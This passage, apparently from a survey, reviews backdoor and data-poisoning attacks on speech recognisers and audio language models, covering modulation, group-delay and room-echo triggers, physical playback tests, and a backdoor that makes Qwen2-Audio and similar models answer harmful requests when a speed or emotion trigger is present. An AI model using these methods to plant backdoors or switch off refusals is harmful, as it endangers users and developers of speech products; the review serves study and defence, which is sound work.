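$$A(t)=a_{\text{center}}+a_{\text{range}}\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi n t}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is here the length of the recording and $n$ the number of swells. In their experiments, $n$ was 3 and the factor went from 0.3 to 2.0. The speech at the top of a swell is therefore 6.7 times as strong in amplitude as it would be at the bottom, a difference of 16.5 decibels. That is a large change, although speech varies so much in loudness anyway that a listener may not find it strange.

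The paper doesn't define their second trigger, which they call frequency modulation, precisely enough to establish what it does. They construct a sine wave $m(t)$ whose frequency varies between 1 and 4 Hz. They say that the trigger imitates variations in pitch, but also that it works by multiplication in the time domain. Multiplying speech by $m(t)$ would leave its pitch almost unchanged and make it fade to silence whenever $m(t)$ crosses zero, about 15 times in a three-second recording. This would be amplitude modulation again, but much more noticeable.

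They poisoned 5% of LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1 and trained four speaker-recognition networks on each.

| | Amplitude modulation | Frequency modulation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 94.76% to 97.98% | 97.05% to 99.23% |
| Largest fall in clean accuracy | 1.84 points | 1.58 points |
| Judged natural by 30 listeners | 96.6% | 90.6% |
| UTMOS above 3 (clean speech: 483 of 500) | 452 of 500 | 371 of 500 |

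The text gives somewhat more favourable figures than these results. It reports that listeners found over 95% of the samples from both methods natural, and that clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 points.

Xiong and colleagues re-tested the amplitude attack with the same number of swells and the same range. On LibriSpeech, the attack succeeded 97.83% of the time against ECAPA-TDNN but only 61.27% against RawNet3, for which Cai and colleagues had reported 96.62%. Its success may depend on training details or on how the system cuts up recordings.

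### Several timbres in one model

A defender could use a speaker-verification model to screen training files for converted voices. To evade this screening, Huang, Yao and colleagues convert only part of each word in *Pmeta-TLA* (2026). A pre-trained speech model turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups those that represent similar sounds. The attacker replaces each vector in one group with an average of the most similar vectors from the trigger speaker. A vocoder then turns the sequence back into sound, with part of the word in a different voice.

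Huang and colleagues describe this as data poisoning, but their attacker also controls the training, which makes it an attack in the outsourced-training setting. The attacker uses that control to train several backdoors at once without harming normal recognition. Let $g_M$ be the gradient for the normal task, and $g_k$ the gradient for backdoor $k$. If the two conflict, meaning $g_k\cdot g_M<0$, the attacker removes the conflicting part:

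$$g_k\leftarrow g_k-\frac{g_k\cdot g_M}{\|g_M\|^2}\,g_M.$$

For example, if $g_M=(1,0)$ and $g_k=(-1,2)$, the backdoor gradient becomes $(0,2)$, which still helps the backdoor but no longer directly opposes the normal task. The attacker combines this adjustment with meta-learning, which prepares the network to learn further backdoors quickly.

With three backdoors, the attack succeeded 98.20% to 99.67% of the time on four command recognisers, using 300 to 450 poisoned files per backdoor. With ordinary training and the same kind of trigger, the success rate was 97.13% to 98.80%. Controlling the training therefore raised the success rate by about one percentage point, and on three of the networks it required 100 to 130 fewer poisoned files per backdoor. A fourth backdoor added afterwards required 250 to 280 files and succeeded at least 97.07% of the time.

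The poisoning rate is unclear. The paper describes its data as 65,000 files covering ten words from the second version of Speech Commands, but that version has only 105,829 files for 35 words, or about 30,000 for ten words on average. Nine hundred poisoned files would be 1.4% of 65,000 or 3% of 30,000.

The evidence for stealth is much weaker than the evidence for success. Huang and colleagues report no listening test, speech-quality score or speaker-similarity score, even though they converted only part of the word to evade speaker-verification models. They also give no clean accuracy for the backdoored models. It is uncertain whether the networks learned the timbres. As the paper describes the attack, each attacked word has its own target and its own timbre, so a network could find the right target from the word plus any trace of the vocoder, without telling the voices apart.

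### Delaying some frequencies more than others

An attacker can change the phase of speech while leaving its frequency content alone. Two earlier attacks, PhaseBack and StealthPhase, overwrite the phase in part of the spectrum with a fixed pattern. PhaseBack's measured success rate varies widely between teams. For ECAPA-TDNN on LibriSpeech, Xiong and colleagues measured 99.12%, Ye and colleagues 82.36%, and Cai and colleagues 65.76%. Xiong's and Cai's teams used the same poisoning rate, so claims in this field that one attack beats another need some caution.

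Xiong and colleagues' own attack, GDBack, applies the same filter to every recording instead of imposing the same phase. The filter is an all-pass filter, which leaves the strength of every frequency unchanged and shifts only its timing:

$$A(z)=\frac{r^2-b\,z^{-1}+z^{-2}}{1-b\,z^{-1}+r^2z^{-2}},\qquad b=2r\cos\omega_c.$$

Here $z^{-1}$ stands for a delay of one sample, $\omega_c$ sets the frequency where the filter acts most strongly, and $r$, between 0 and 1, sets how concentrated the effect is. The top and bottom have the same coefficients in reverse order. This gives them equal magnitude at every frequency, so $|A|=1$. Only the phase changes. Applying the filter $K$ times delays a narrow band of sound around frequency $\omega$ by

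$$\tau(\omega)=-K\,\frac{d}{d\omega}\angle A(e^{i\omega}),$$

which engineers call the group delay.

In the main experiments, $r$ was 0.9, $K$ was 10 and the centre frequency was 4 kHz. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, the formula gives a delay of 191 samples, or 11.9 milliseconds, at 4 kHz. The delay is 0.8 milliseconds at 3 kHz and less than 0.2 milliseconds at 1 kHz, so part of the hiss in a spoken "s" arrives slightly later than the rest.

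Xiong and colleagues used 251 speakers from each of LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1 and poisoned 5% of the recordings.

| Network | Attack success rate, LibriSpeech | Attack success rate, VoxCeleb1 |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 99.70% | 94.66% |
| x-vector | 98.71% | 97.82% |
| RawNet3 | 94.89% | 96.24% |

GDBack lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.85 points. Its altered speech had an average UTMOS score of 4.03, against 4.08 for clean speech. Whisper's word error rate rose only from 6.48% to 6.73%, so the words remained intelligible. Among the seven attacks Xiong and colleagues compared, GDBack ranked first on UTMOS and on another quality-prediction program, but fifth on the third.

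#### Why a magnitude spectrogram can reveal the delay

RawNet3 takes the raw waveform as input, so it can detect phase directly. ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector take spectral features, which normally discard phase, yet in most cases the attack worked at least as well on them as on RawNet3, which Xiong and colleagues do not explain.

One experiment tested the signal's phase and magnitude separately. Keeping the altered phase made ECAPA-TDNN choose the target 99.80% of the time. Keeping only the magnitude lowered the rate to 0.30%, about the same as for clean speech, and undoing the filter's phase change lowered it to 0.10%. These results confirm that the phase change activates the backdoor, but they don't explain how a network without access to phase detects it.

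The likely explanation is that an all-pass filter preserves the magnitude spectrum of the whole recording, but not that of each short frame. A click contains all frequencies at the same moment, so it appears in a spectrogram as a straight vertical line. The filter delays the part near 4 kHz by 12 milliseconds. If the frames are 10 milliseconds apart, a common setting, that part of the line moves by about one frame. A steady tone would look the same after filtering, but speech is full of sudden changes.

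The tests with altered filter settings fit this explanation. Xiong and colleagues trained ECAPA-TDNN with the standard filter, then varied $r$ and $K$ separately at test time. The two sets of results together form a single rising sequence when sorted by the delay the formula gives at 4 kHz.

| Filter at test time | Delay at 4 kHz | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| $r=0.50$, $K=10$ | 2.1 ms | 0.0% |
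| $r=0.90$, $K=2$ | 2.4 ms | 0.6% |
| $r=0.70$, $K=10$ | 3.7 ms | 1.9% |
| $r=0.90$, $K=4$ | 4.8 ms | 16.6% |
| $r=0.80$, $K=10$ | 5.7 ms | 39.2% |
| $r=0.90$, $K=6$ | 7.1 ms | 67.9% |
| $r=0.85$, $K=10$ | 7.8 ms | 85.3% |
| $r=0.90$, $K=8$ | 9.5 ms | 94.4% |
| $r=0.90$, $K=10$ (as trained) | 11.9 ms | 98.7% |

Delays longer than the one used in training also worked, with success rates of at least 95.7%. The network seems to respond when sound near 4 kHz is late enough, whichever setting causes the delay. However, moving the centre frequency to 3.5 or 4.5 kHz reduced the success rate to 0.9% and 1.5%, respectively.

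Removing everything above 3.4 kHz should have removed most of the delayed sound, but the attack's success rate on ECAPA-TDNN was still 98.92%. Clean accuracy fell to 13.59%, so the model may have assigned filtered speech to the target speaker with or without the trigger. Xiong and colleagues don't report how often it did this without the trigger. RawNet3 kept a clean accuracy of 94.13% and a success rate of 98.21%, which suggests that it can use the smaller delays at lower frequencies.

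### Speech that the attacker has to process first

Most of these triggers run through the entire recording, so the attacker does not have to match a start time. When Xiong and colleagues shifted recordings by 80 milliseconds, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. Amplitude modulation is a partial exception because its three swells are spread over the whole recording. A system that analyses three seconds of a six-second recording would receive only one and a half of them.

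The disadvantage of these triggers is that the attacker must process the speech before it reaches the model. An attacker can add a tone by playing it while the victim is talking, but can't lower the pitch of a live voice from across the room. Several papers nevertheless claim that their attacks are practical in the real world, and four of them report physical tests.

| Trigger | Study | Playback and recording | Attack success rate |
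|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Cai and colleagues | Computer speaker to phone, 0.5 m | 53% |
| Timbre | Cai and colleagues | Computer speaker to phone, 0.5 m | 80% |
| Tempo | Ye and colleagues | Loudspeaker to portable recorder, conference room | 90% |
| Amplitude modulation | Cai and colleagues | Computer speaker, ordinary room | 81% |
| Frequency modulation | Cai and colleagues | Computer speaker, ordinary room | 83% |
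| Group delay | Xiong and colleagues | Phone to computer, 1 m | 78% to 99% |

All six tests played recordings that the researchers had already altered by computer. They show that the triggers can survive a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, but none involved a person speaking live. The tests also didn't report clean accuracy for unaltered recordings played the same way. This omission matters most for GDBack, because simulated half-second echoes reduced ECAPA-TDNN's clean accuracy from 98.9% to 55.3%.

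The tests do support one realistic attack. A stranger could record their own voice, alter it and play it to a voice-login system that identifies people from a fixed list. Ye and colleagues and the modulation paper both describe an outsider getting in this way. The attacker can process the speech beforehand because it is their own, but the system must accept a played recording. The method cannot turn a command that somebody else speaks into a different one.

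Huang and colleagues report no physical test, but they suggest that an attacker inside a speech service could alter customers' recordings before they reach the model. That would work on live speech, but an attacker with that much access could probably change the model's answers directly. The attacker would not need to process the recordings if the trigger were a particular person's unmodified voice, or if a room's echoes altered the speech before it reached the microphone.

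## Playing audio triggers through loudspeakers and rooms

A trigger changes on its way from a loudspeaker to a microphone. In open air, sound pressure halves each time the distance doubles, a loss of 6 decibels, so a trigger played from 2 metres away arrives 12 decibels weaker than one played from 0.5 metres. Indoors the loss is usually smaller because sound reflected off the walls also reaches the microphone, but these echoes overlap with the trigger and distort it. The equipment distorts it too, because small loudspeakers reproduce low notes poorly and cheap microphones are more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. The microphone also picks up fans, traffic and other voices, and moving the loudspeaker further away makes the trigger quieter relative to this noise.

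### Room impulse responses

If a loudspeaker emits a very short click, the microphone picks up the click and then a series of fainter copies reflected off the walls, floor and furniture. This sequence is the room impulse response, $h$. It describes how the room changes a sound travelling from the loudspeaker to the microphone, and moving either device changes $h$.

Each sample of a digital sound acts like a click of a certain size, followed by its own echoes. Convolution adds all of these together. If the loudspeaker plays a trigger $g$, the microphone receives

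$$y[n]=\sum_k h[k]\,g[n-k].$$

Suppose there is only the direct sound and one echo, which arrives two samples later at half strength. Then $h=(1,\,0,\,0.5)$. A trigger $g=(2,\,-4,\,6)$ becomes:

| Sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sound | 2 | −4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Echo | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| At the microphone | 2 | −4 | 7 | −2 | 3 |

The trigger is now five samples long instead of three, and its third sample has changed from 6 to 7. A real room produces many echoes, and they arrive later than the one in this example. An echo that travels 2 metres further than the direct sound arrives 5.8 milliseconds after it, or 93 samples later at 16 kHz.

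Echoes also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. A half-strength echo with a delay of $d$ seconds multiplies the amplitude at frequency $f$ by

$$|H(f)|=\left|1+0.5\,e^{-2\pi i f d}\right|,$$

which lies between 0.5 and 1.5. With a delay of 5.8 milliseconds, the factor is 1.5 near 172 Hz and 0.5 near 257 Hz. Two parts of a trigger that were equally strong at the loudspeaker can therefore differ by a factor of three at the microphone. If the microphone moves, the delay changes and different frequencies become strong or weak.

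### Why simulated rooms help

A network trained only on an echo-free trigger may rely on details that are lost when the trigger plays in a room. To address this, Shi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both simulated rooms during training. Shi and colleagues used an everyday sound, such as a bird chirp, as the trigger, while Zhang and colleagues used a quiet pattern playing in a loop.

Zhang and colleagues used the image method, which treats each reflection as a second loudspeaker behind the wall, like an object's reflection in a mirror. The distance from this imaginary loudspeaker to the microphone determines how late and how weak the echo is. They randomly chose the dimensions of a box-shaped room, its reverberation time, and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. They repeated this until they had as many impulse responses as training recordings. In the data-poisoning setting,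 they then convolved the trigger with one of these responses, $r_i$, before adding it to a recording:

$$\tilde x_i=x_i+r_i*\mathrm{clip}(\mathrm{roll}(g)).$$

The loss for the poisoned files is now an average over many rooms. A network that relies on a single frequency to detect the trigger does badly, because the trigger's strength at that frequency varies from file to file. Combining many frequencies works better. In the one-echo example, the echo can multiply the amplitude at any one frequency by anything from 0.5 to 1.5, but it multiplies the average power over all frequencies by $1+0.5^2=1.25$ whatever the delay. Training on many rooms favours features that are similarly stable.

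Such a network can handle an unfamiliar room as another variation of the kind in its training data, but only if the room is reasonably similar to the simulated ones, which were box-shaped and had no furniture or people.

### Pre-mixed playback

In pre-mixed playback, researchers add the trigger to a recording digitally and then play the mixture aloud. Speech and trigger come from the same loudspeaker, so the same impulse response applies to both:

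$$y=h*(s+g)+n=h*s+h*g+n.$$

The researchers set the relative loudness and timing of the two sounds in advance, and neither changes on the way to the microphone.

Shi and colleagues ran this test in three rooms at distances of 0.5 to 2 metres. Zhang and colleagues used two offices and an apartment, with the microphone 1, 1.5 or 2 metres from the loudspeaker. They played 200 Speech Commands recordings at 60 dB, about the level of conversation, and recorded them with a USB microphone. They attacked the small convolutional network in all their loudspeaker tests. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates across rooms and distances.

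| Study and setting | Without simulated rooms | With simulated rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, outsourced training | 66.5% to 85.0% | 93.0% to 99.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, data poisoning | 41.0% to 49.5% | 80.5% to 90.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, outsourced training | 63.0% to 75.5% | 84.0% to 93.0% |

These triggers succeeded around 99% of the time on stored recordings but much less often when played in a real room. Adding simulated room echoes to the triggers recovered most of the loss. In the 2024 data-poisoning attack, it raised the average success rate from 44.7% to 86.6%. Controlling the training as well raised it only to 88.5%. Being limited to poisoning data therefore made little difference in this test, since an attacker can add simulated echoes to a trigger before uploading the files.

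Success rates did not clearly differ between 1 and 2 metres. With 200 recordings, a success rate near 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and most of the differences between the two distances could be due to chance. This is expected when the speech and trigger are mixed before playback, because moving the loudspeaker farther away weakens both together.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how accurately their network classified recordings played through the air without the trigger, so we can't tell how often it would have chosen the target label anyway. With 30 possible labels, it probably wouldn't have done so often. But the network recognised fewer than 73% of clean stored recordings, and echoes probably lowered its accuracy further. Zhang and colleagues also don't say whether the 200 recordings came from the test set or included some the network had trained on.

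Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, replayed three kinds of triggered recording in a meeting room to test a backdoor detector. They used ten recordings for each combination of trigger and task, and captured them on three phones. The attack success rate was 100% for speaker recognition and averaged 90% to 100% for command recognition. With only ten recordings, however, an attack that works 75% of the time would still score 100% in about one test in 18.

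TrojanRoom, a 2024 attack, uses the impulse response $h$ of a particular room as its trigger, so that $T(x)=h*x$. Training on simulated rooms teaches a network to ignore echoes, whereas this attack teaches it to respond to the echoes of one room. In principle the attacker doesn't have to play anything, because a person's speech acquires the trigger when they talk in that room. Wang and colleagues instead used recordings that already contained the trigger room's echoes and played them in a meeting room, which added a second set. The average success rate on commands was 93.3%, so the trigger can survive the echoes of a second room. This test doesn't show that the backdoor responds to someone speaking in the original room.

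### Live playback

In live playback, a loudspeaker plays the trigger while a person speaks. The two sounds reach the microphone by different paths, and their relative loudness depends on how loudly the person talks. An attacker who wants to change someone else's command faces these conditions.

Shi and colleagues played their trigger at 55, 65 and 75 dB while four people spoke. The attack success rate was above 94% even at 55 dB.

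Zhang and colleagues had three people read command words ten times in the larger of the two offices. The loudspeaker was 1 or 2 metres from the person and repeated the trigger continuously.

| Setting | Without simulated rooms | With simulated rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 35.0% to 41.0% | 65.5% to 72.0% |
| Outsourced training | 40.5% to 44.0% | 73.0% to 76.0% |

With simulated rooms, the attack averaged 68.2% in one setting and 74.4% in the other when people spoke live. For pre-mixed playback in the same office, the averages were 88.2% and 91.3%, which are 20 and 17 points higher.

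A more recent experiment suggests that the separate paths are not enough on their own to explain this. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, played recorded speech and a trigger at a distance of 1 metre, first from one loudspeaker and then from two on opposite sides of the microphone. The backdoored recogniser's word error rate was 80.7% with one loudspeaker and 82.7% with two, compared with 99.9% when the speech and trigger were mixed digitally. Their trigger was about as loud as the speech, however, so separate paths may still matter for a much quieter one. The three volunteers may also have spoken more loudly than the 60 dB recordings, or the network may have handled unfamiliar live voices differently.

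The abstract of the 2024 paper gives an attack success rate of more than 81.0% "under digital and physical attack scenarios", alongside a digital figure of 98.2%. The paper doesn't explain the 81.0%, but it seems to be an average. The mean of the 30 test conditions with simulated rooms and no added noise, 18 of them pre-mixed and 12 live, is 81.05%. The lowest pre-mixed result was 80.5%, and the highest rate for live speech in any condition was 76.0%. A reader would naturally take 81.0% for a minimum, because the digital figure is the lowest result in its group.

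#### Adding white noise

Zhang and colleagues then played white noise from another loudspeaker at 45 or 55 dB. They tested only the trigger from outsourced training, because it was the quieter of the two.

| Playback | No added noise | 45 dB noise | 55 dB noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mixed | 84.0% to 93.0% | 82.0% to 87.0% | 79.0% to 84.5% |
| Live | 73.0% to 76.0% | 66.0% to 69.5% | 63.0% to 67.0% |

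For one of the live speakers, the rate fell by 11.5 points, from 74.5% to 63.0%. The paper describes the loss as only 9.5 points, but that is the largest drop in the pre-mixed tests.

Even so, raising the white noise from 45 to 55 dB, a tenfold increase in power, lowered the average success rate by only 1.4 points with pre-mixed playback and 2.8 with live playback. The office's own noise measured 40.8 dB, so a trigger quieter than that would have had less than 4% of the power of the 55 dB noise. A network could still detect such a trigger by combining evidence from the whole recording. But the paper doesn't give the trigger's volume in the live tests, so it may have been louder than the room noise. A television or a second conversation might also interfere more than white noise, which is steady and sounds nothing like speech.

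### Audibility against reliability

The live results suggest that triggers people can hear work better than ones they cannot. Shi and colleagues reported success rates above 94% with audible triggers, while Zhang and colleagues reached at most 76.0% with an inaudible one. If Zhang and colleagues' trigger really was quieter than the office noise, and both teams measured sound levels at similar distances, then the bird chirp and similar sounds used by Shi and colleagues were at least 14 decibels louder even at their lowest setting, or about 25 times as powerful.

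Loudness was not the only difference. Shi and colleagues used a short everyday sound, and the 2024 team used a continuous artificial one. The rooms, loudspeakers, human speakers and networks also differed, and a network that misclassifies a quarter of clean recordings may not be typical. The comparison therefore cannot show how many of the missing points are due to volume. An experiment could measure this by playing one trigger at levels from inaudible to obvious, in the same room and against the same network. Shi and colleagues' lowest level was already easy to hear in an ordinary office, and the 2024 paper did not include a louder version of its trigger.

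Fortier and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed only the volume. Their clicks had a success rate 8.5 percentage points higher at the loudest setting than at the quietest, 6 decibels below it. They trained on varied volumes because an attacker can't keep the volume constant in practice. The range they covered is narrow, since doubling the distance in open air also lowers the level by 6 decibels. They also added the clicks digitally. Koffas and colleagues' ultrasonic trigger, which worked reliably on a phone only when nobody was talking, also fits the pattern.

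The 2024 paper's figures may show the same trade-off. Its headline trigger-to-noise ratios are much higher than those for the small network on stored Speech Commands recordings. Zhang and colleagues present the headline ratios as evidence of inaudibility in real-world attacks, but don't say which experiment produced them. If the ratios come from the loudspeaker tests, the triggers had to be about 19 and 65 decibels louder, relative to the noise, to work in a room.

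Whether a trigger is audible also depends on where people are. Suppose it reaches a microphone 2 metres from the loudspeaker at 35 dB, in an office with 41 dB of background noise. Ignoring echoes, it reaches someone sitting 0.5 metres from the loudspeaker at 47 dB, which is louder than the background. An attacker therefore can't ensure that a trigger is inaudible just by setting its level at the microphone.

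### Smart speakers, longer distances and more voices

Neither Shi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a commercial assistant with its usual audio processing. Such a device may use echo cancellation, which subtracts the sound of its own loudspeaker from what its microphones pick up. This could remove a trigger hidden in music the assistant was playing, but would not remove one played by a separate loudspeaker. Noise suppression is likely to matter more, because it reduces steady background sound, and a quiet trigger played in a continuous loop is similar. A voice-activity detector could also discard parts of a recording without speech. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a 2024 attack on Whisper that such a detector mitigates, because the triggers are environmental sounds unrelated to speech.

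The distances were also short. Two metres is reasonable for a phone or laptop, but people often talk to a smart speaker from across the room, where echoes can be stronger than the direct sound. Seven volunteers in total cannot represent the range of accents, ages and speaking volumes among voice assistant users.

Newer experiments fill few of these gaps. Nafez and colleagues played 50 English sentences through a loudspeaker in a small office, 1.5 metres from the microphone, and got results only modestly worse than in their digital test. They timed the trigger as in the digital experiment, so the test included neither a live speaker nor unpredictable timing. Yun and colleagues also used recorded speech in their two-loudspeaker test, at half the maximum distance of the earlier studies.

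*Ouroboros* (2026) puts the backdoor in the speech-enhancement model, which cleans up a recording before another system uses it. The trigger is ordinary clean speech, and the backdoored model responds by producing near silence. In a quiet room with noise of no more than 30 dB, the attack succeeded on 96.7% to 100% of 60 smartphone recordings, depending on the model. These results do not show whether a noise suppressor without a backdoor would remove a trigger meant for the recogniser that follows it.

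## Backdoors in large speech and audio language models

The attacks described so far mostly target small networks that one team trains for one job. Developers of speech products can now start from a large model that someone else has trained on thousands of hours of audio. They fine-tune it by training it a little further on their own recordings, or connect it to a language model that answers questions about what was said. If the original model contains a backdoor that survives these steps, every product built on it has the backdoor too. These large models also write text instead of picking one of ten labels as a command recogniser does, so an attacker can make them insert a sentence, delete a "not" or answer a request they should refuse.

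### Encoder, connector and language model

*Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical speech language model as a chain of three parts. The audio encoder turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, one for each short stretch of sound. The connector, a small network, converts these vectors into a form the language model can use, because the language model's own vectors stand for pieces of words, called tokens. The language model receives the converted audio with a written instruction, such as "What is the emotion of the speaker in the audio?", and writes its answer one token at a time.

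Other products use a simpler arrangement in which a speech recogniser passes only a transcript to a language model. Unlike in the three-part design, the language model then has no access to the speaker's voice or tone.

In both designs, training minimises

$$L=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x),$$

where $x$ is the recording and $y_1, y_2,\dots$ are the tokens of the correct text. A poisoned example has altered text in place of an altered label. If the target is a fixed sentence, the attack success rate is the share of triggered recordings for which the model writes exactly that sentence. If the attacker only wants to ruin the transcript, researchers report the word error rate, which is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

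### A sound that stands for a phrase

In 2024, Bartolini and colleagues attacked Whisper through data poisoning. In their scenario, a robotics laboratory that wants to give spoken orders to a vehicle downloads a set of recorded instructions and fine-tunes Whisper on it, unaware that the publisher has poisoned some of the files.

The attacker wants many people to download the dataset, so it has to be good. Bartolini and colleagues wrote 100 instructions, from "stop" to errands with several steps, and had seven people read them. The training set had 1,700 files, made up of 560 of the 700 recordings, copies of them with laboratory or industrial noise added, and some noise-only clips with empty transcripts. The noise was meant to make the fine-tuned model more robust. It may also help the attack, since a model that learns to ignore ordinary background noise is less likely to confuse it with the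 trigger.

Attacks on small classifiers had already used everyday sounds as triggers, but only to change the label of a single word. Bartolini and colleagues instead joined the trigger sound to a recording and a target phrase to its transcript. The model learns to treat the sound as if it were the spoken phrase, which can be several words long. They used different sounds for phrases of different lengths. They found Whisper highly vulnerable, but tested only its smallest version, which has 39 million parameters, compared with over a billion in the largest.

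Bartolini and colleagues tried Silero VAD, a voice activity detector, as a defence. It works on short frames, which suits an attack whose trigger has its own part of the recording. How much it reduced the attack's effectiveness depended on the sound and the test conditions. Earlier researchers, whose attack used silent padding, had found such detectors ineffective. Bartolini and colleagues suspect that those researchers used the default settings, and report that adjusting them can make a large difference.

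### Speed, emotion, noise, accent and volume

A detector that keeps all speech is less useful when the trigger is a property of the speech. *Hidden in the Noise* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared five triggers (speed, emotion, background noise, accent and volume) on three models that answer spoken questions: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o.

The backdoor is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present and refuse them otherwise. Lin and colleagues built a set of 2,000 such requests in nine categories, including fraud and malware, and poisoned 5% of the training data. They describe an attacker who has full access to the model but doesn't control its training, though the main experiments require only the ability to alter training data.

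The table gives averages over the three models. Its last two columns show the attack success rate after each defence.

| Trigger | Harmful requests refused without the trigger | Attack success rate | After voice activity detection | After Fine-Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 100% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Emotion | 99.3% | 100% | 76.3% | 1.6% |
| Noise | 99.3% | 88.7% | 1.3% | 30.9% |
| Accent | 98.9% | 51.1% | 41.7% | 33.8% |
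| Volume | 89.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

The models learned the speed and emotion triggers perfectly but could not learn the volume trigger. Making a recording louder by a factor $\alpha$ adds the same amount, $\log\alpha$, to every cell of a logarithmic spectrogram and leaves the pattern unchanged. People record speech at many volumes, so an encoder trained on a large collection has probably learned to ignore such shifts. Lin and colleagues likewise conclude that current encoders are not very sensitive to volume.

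It is less clear what the models learned from the emotion trigger. The published formula adds a quiet signal to the recording, but no fixed added signal could reproduce the differences in pitch, rhythm and loudness between an angry voice and a calm one.

On three other collections of harmful requests, poisoning with the accent trigger seems to have weakened the models' refusals in general more than it created a backdoor. The attack success rate was 53.0% on AdvBench and 52.0% on JailbreakBench, but the same models failed to refuse about 45% of those requests without the accent. On the third collection, they complied with only 8.0% of requests with the accent and failed to refuse 19.3% without it. The speed trigger had a much more specific effect. On AdvBench, the models refused 98.0% of requests at normal speed and answered 99.4% at the altered speed.

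Voice activity detection almost eliminated the noise backdoor. The detector can only keep or discard whole frames, so it can't remove noise that overlaps a word. The models had therefore probably learned to detect the noise in the pauses. The speed and emotion backdoors mostly survived on Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, but on Qwen2-Audio their success rates fell to 55% and 35%.

Fine-Mixing combines the parameters of the backdoored model with those of a clean one. Its results differed considerably across three models, which the averages do not show. Qwen2-Audio lost the emotion and noise backdoors and still refused every untriggered harmful request, but the speed trigger still worked 65% of the time. MiniCPM-o still answered 94.2% of requests with the speed trigger. Qwen2.5-Omni began to give irrelevant answers, so the defence had largely broken it. The refusal rate is also a poor guide to usefulness,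 since a model that refused everything would score 100%.

### Which part carries the backdoor

Fortier and colleagues built a speech language model from interchangeable parts so that they could poison each one separately. The model transcribes speech and identifies the speaker's emotion, gender and age. The trigger was a typewriter click, played at the same volume and placed at random as in Fortier's earlier attack on speaker identification. In the data-poisoning setting, they altered 7.5% of the recordings when attacking emotion, gender or age and 5% when attacking transcription. The target outputs were "angry" for emotion, "female" for gender, 25 for age and "This is a malicious sentence." for transcription.

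One click was not enough to replace an entire transcript. The model writes each word mainly from the sound around it, so a click at the start has little effect on words several seconds later. For transcription, Fortier and colleagues therefore repeated the click every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. Repeating it for emotion recognition lowered the attack's success rate by about 10 percentage points.

They tested four encoders on three datasets. Across the four tasks, the attack succeeded 93.7% to 99.2% of the time with WavLM and 90.1% to 99.4% with Whisper. With HuBERT, it succeeded 90.8% of the time on transcription and 97.9% on emotion. The most resistant encoder was wav2vec 2.0, where the attack succeeded 93.9% of the time on transcription but only 74.1% on emotion, 75.4% on gender and 51.8% on age.

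They then used WavLM to find out which parts must be exposed to the poisoned data. In the first seven rows below, any part not trained on poisoned data came from a clean model and was kept fixed. In the last three, one part came from the fully poisoned model and the other two were trained on clean data.

| Setup | Attack success rate, transcription | Attack success rate, emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All parts trained on poisoned data | 99.2% | 93.7% |
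| All except the encoder | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| All except the connector | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| All except the language model | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model only | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Poisoned encoder reused with clean training | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Poisoned connector reused with clean training | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Poisoned language model reused with clean training | 0.0% | 17.2% |

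Keeping one part clean did not protect the system, because the other two learned the backdoor. This was true even when the clean part was the encoder. Fortier and colleagues found that the click barely changed a clean encoder's output, but the later parts still learned from that small change.

The last three rows matter most to a developer who downloads one component of a model and trains the rest. The backdoor carried over only through the encoder, and only for emotion. The 17.2% and 19.1% figures are not evidence of a backdoor, since random guessing among six emotions would produce "angry" about 17% of the time.

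To see where the other backdoors disappeared, Fortier and colleagues took 100 recordings and measured the cosine similarity between their vectors with and without the click (1 means the same direction). In the poisoned encoder's output, the similarity was 0.62 for transcription and between 0.77 and 0.87 for the other tasks. In the output of a connector trained on clean data, it rose to almost 1 for transcription, gender and age, but only to 0.93 for emotion.

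This is unsurprising for transcription. The new connector and language model never learned to produce the target sentence because clean recordings don't contain it. That cannot explain the results for gender and age, where the target is an ordinary answer. Fortier and colleagues suggest that clean training removes a backdoor when its target clearly conflicts with the recording. A recording of a man is strong evidence against "female", but the same sentence might sound angry or afraid, and even the clean model identified only 61.2% of emotions correctly. A small remaining shift could therefore be enough to change the emotion the model reports.

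Fortier and colleagues tested one defence, activation clustering, which looks for poisoned training files by dividing the encoder's vectors for a target class into two groups. For emotion, age and transcription, the groups separated men from women instead of poisoned files from clean ones. With four groups, the poisoned files ended up together, but the researchers found that number by trial and error, and a defender would not know which group to remove.

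### One poisoned encoder in many applications

An attacker who publishes an encoder doesn't know what developers will use it for. It might end up in a dictation program, a translator or a voice lock, and no single target label makes sense for all of them. Yun and colleagues therefore designed FAB, an attack that makes the encoder nearly useless while the trigger is playing instead of forcing a particular output.

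The attacker downloads a clean encoder, retrains it and uploads the altered version. The retraining minimises

$$L_{\text{FAB}}=1000\,L_{\text{back}}+L_{\text{benign}},\qquad L_{\text{back}}=1-\frac{\hat o\cdot v}{\|\hat o\|\,\|v\|}.$$

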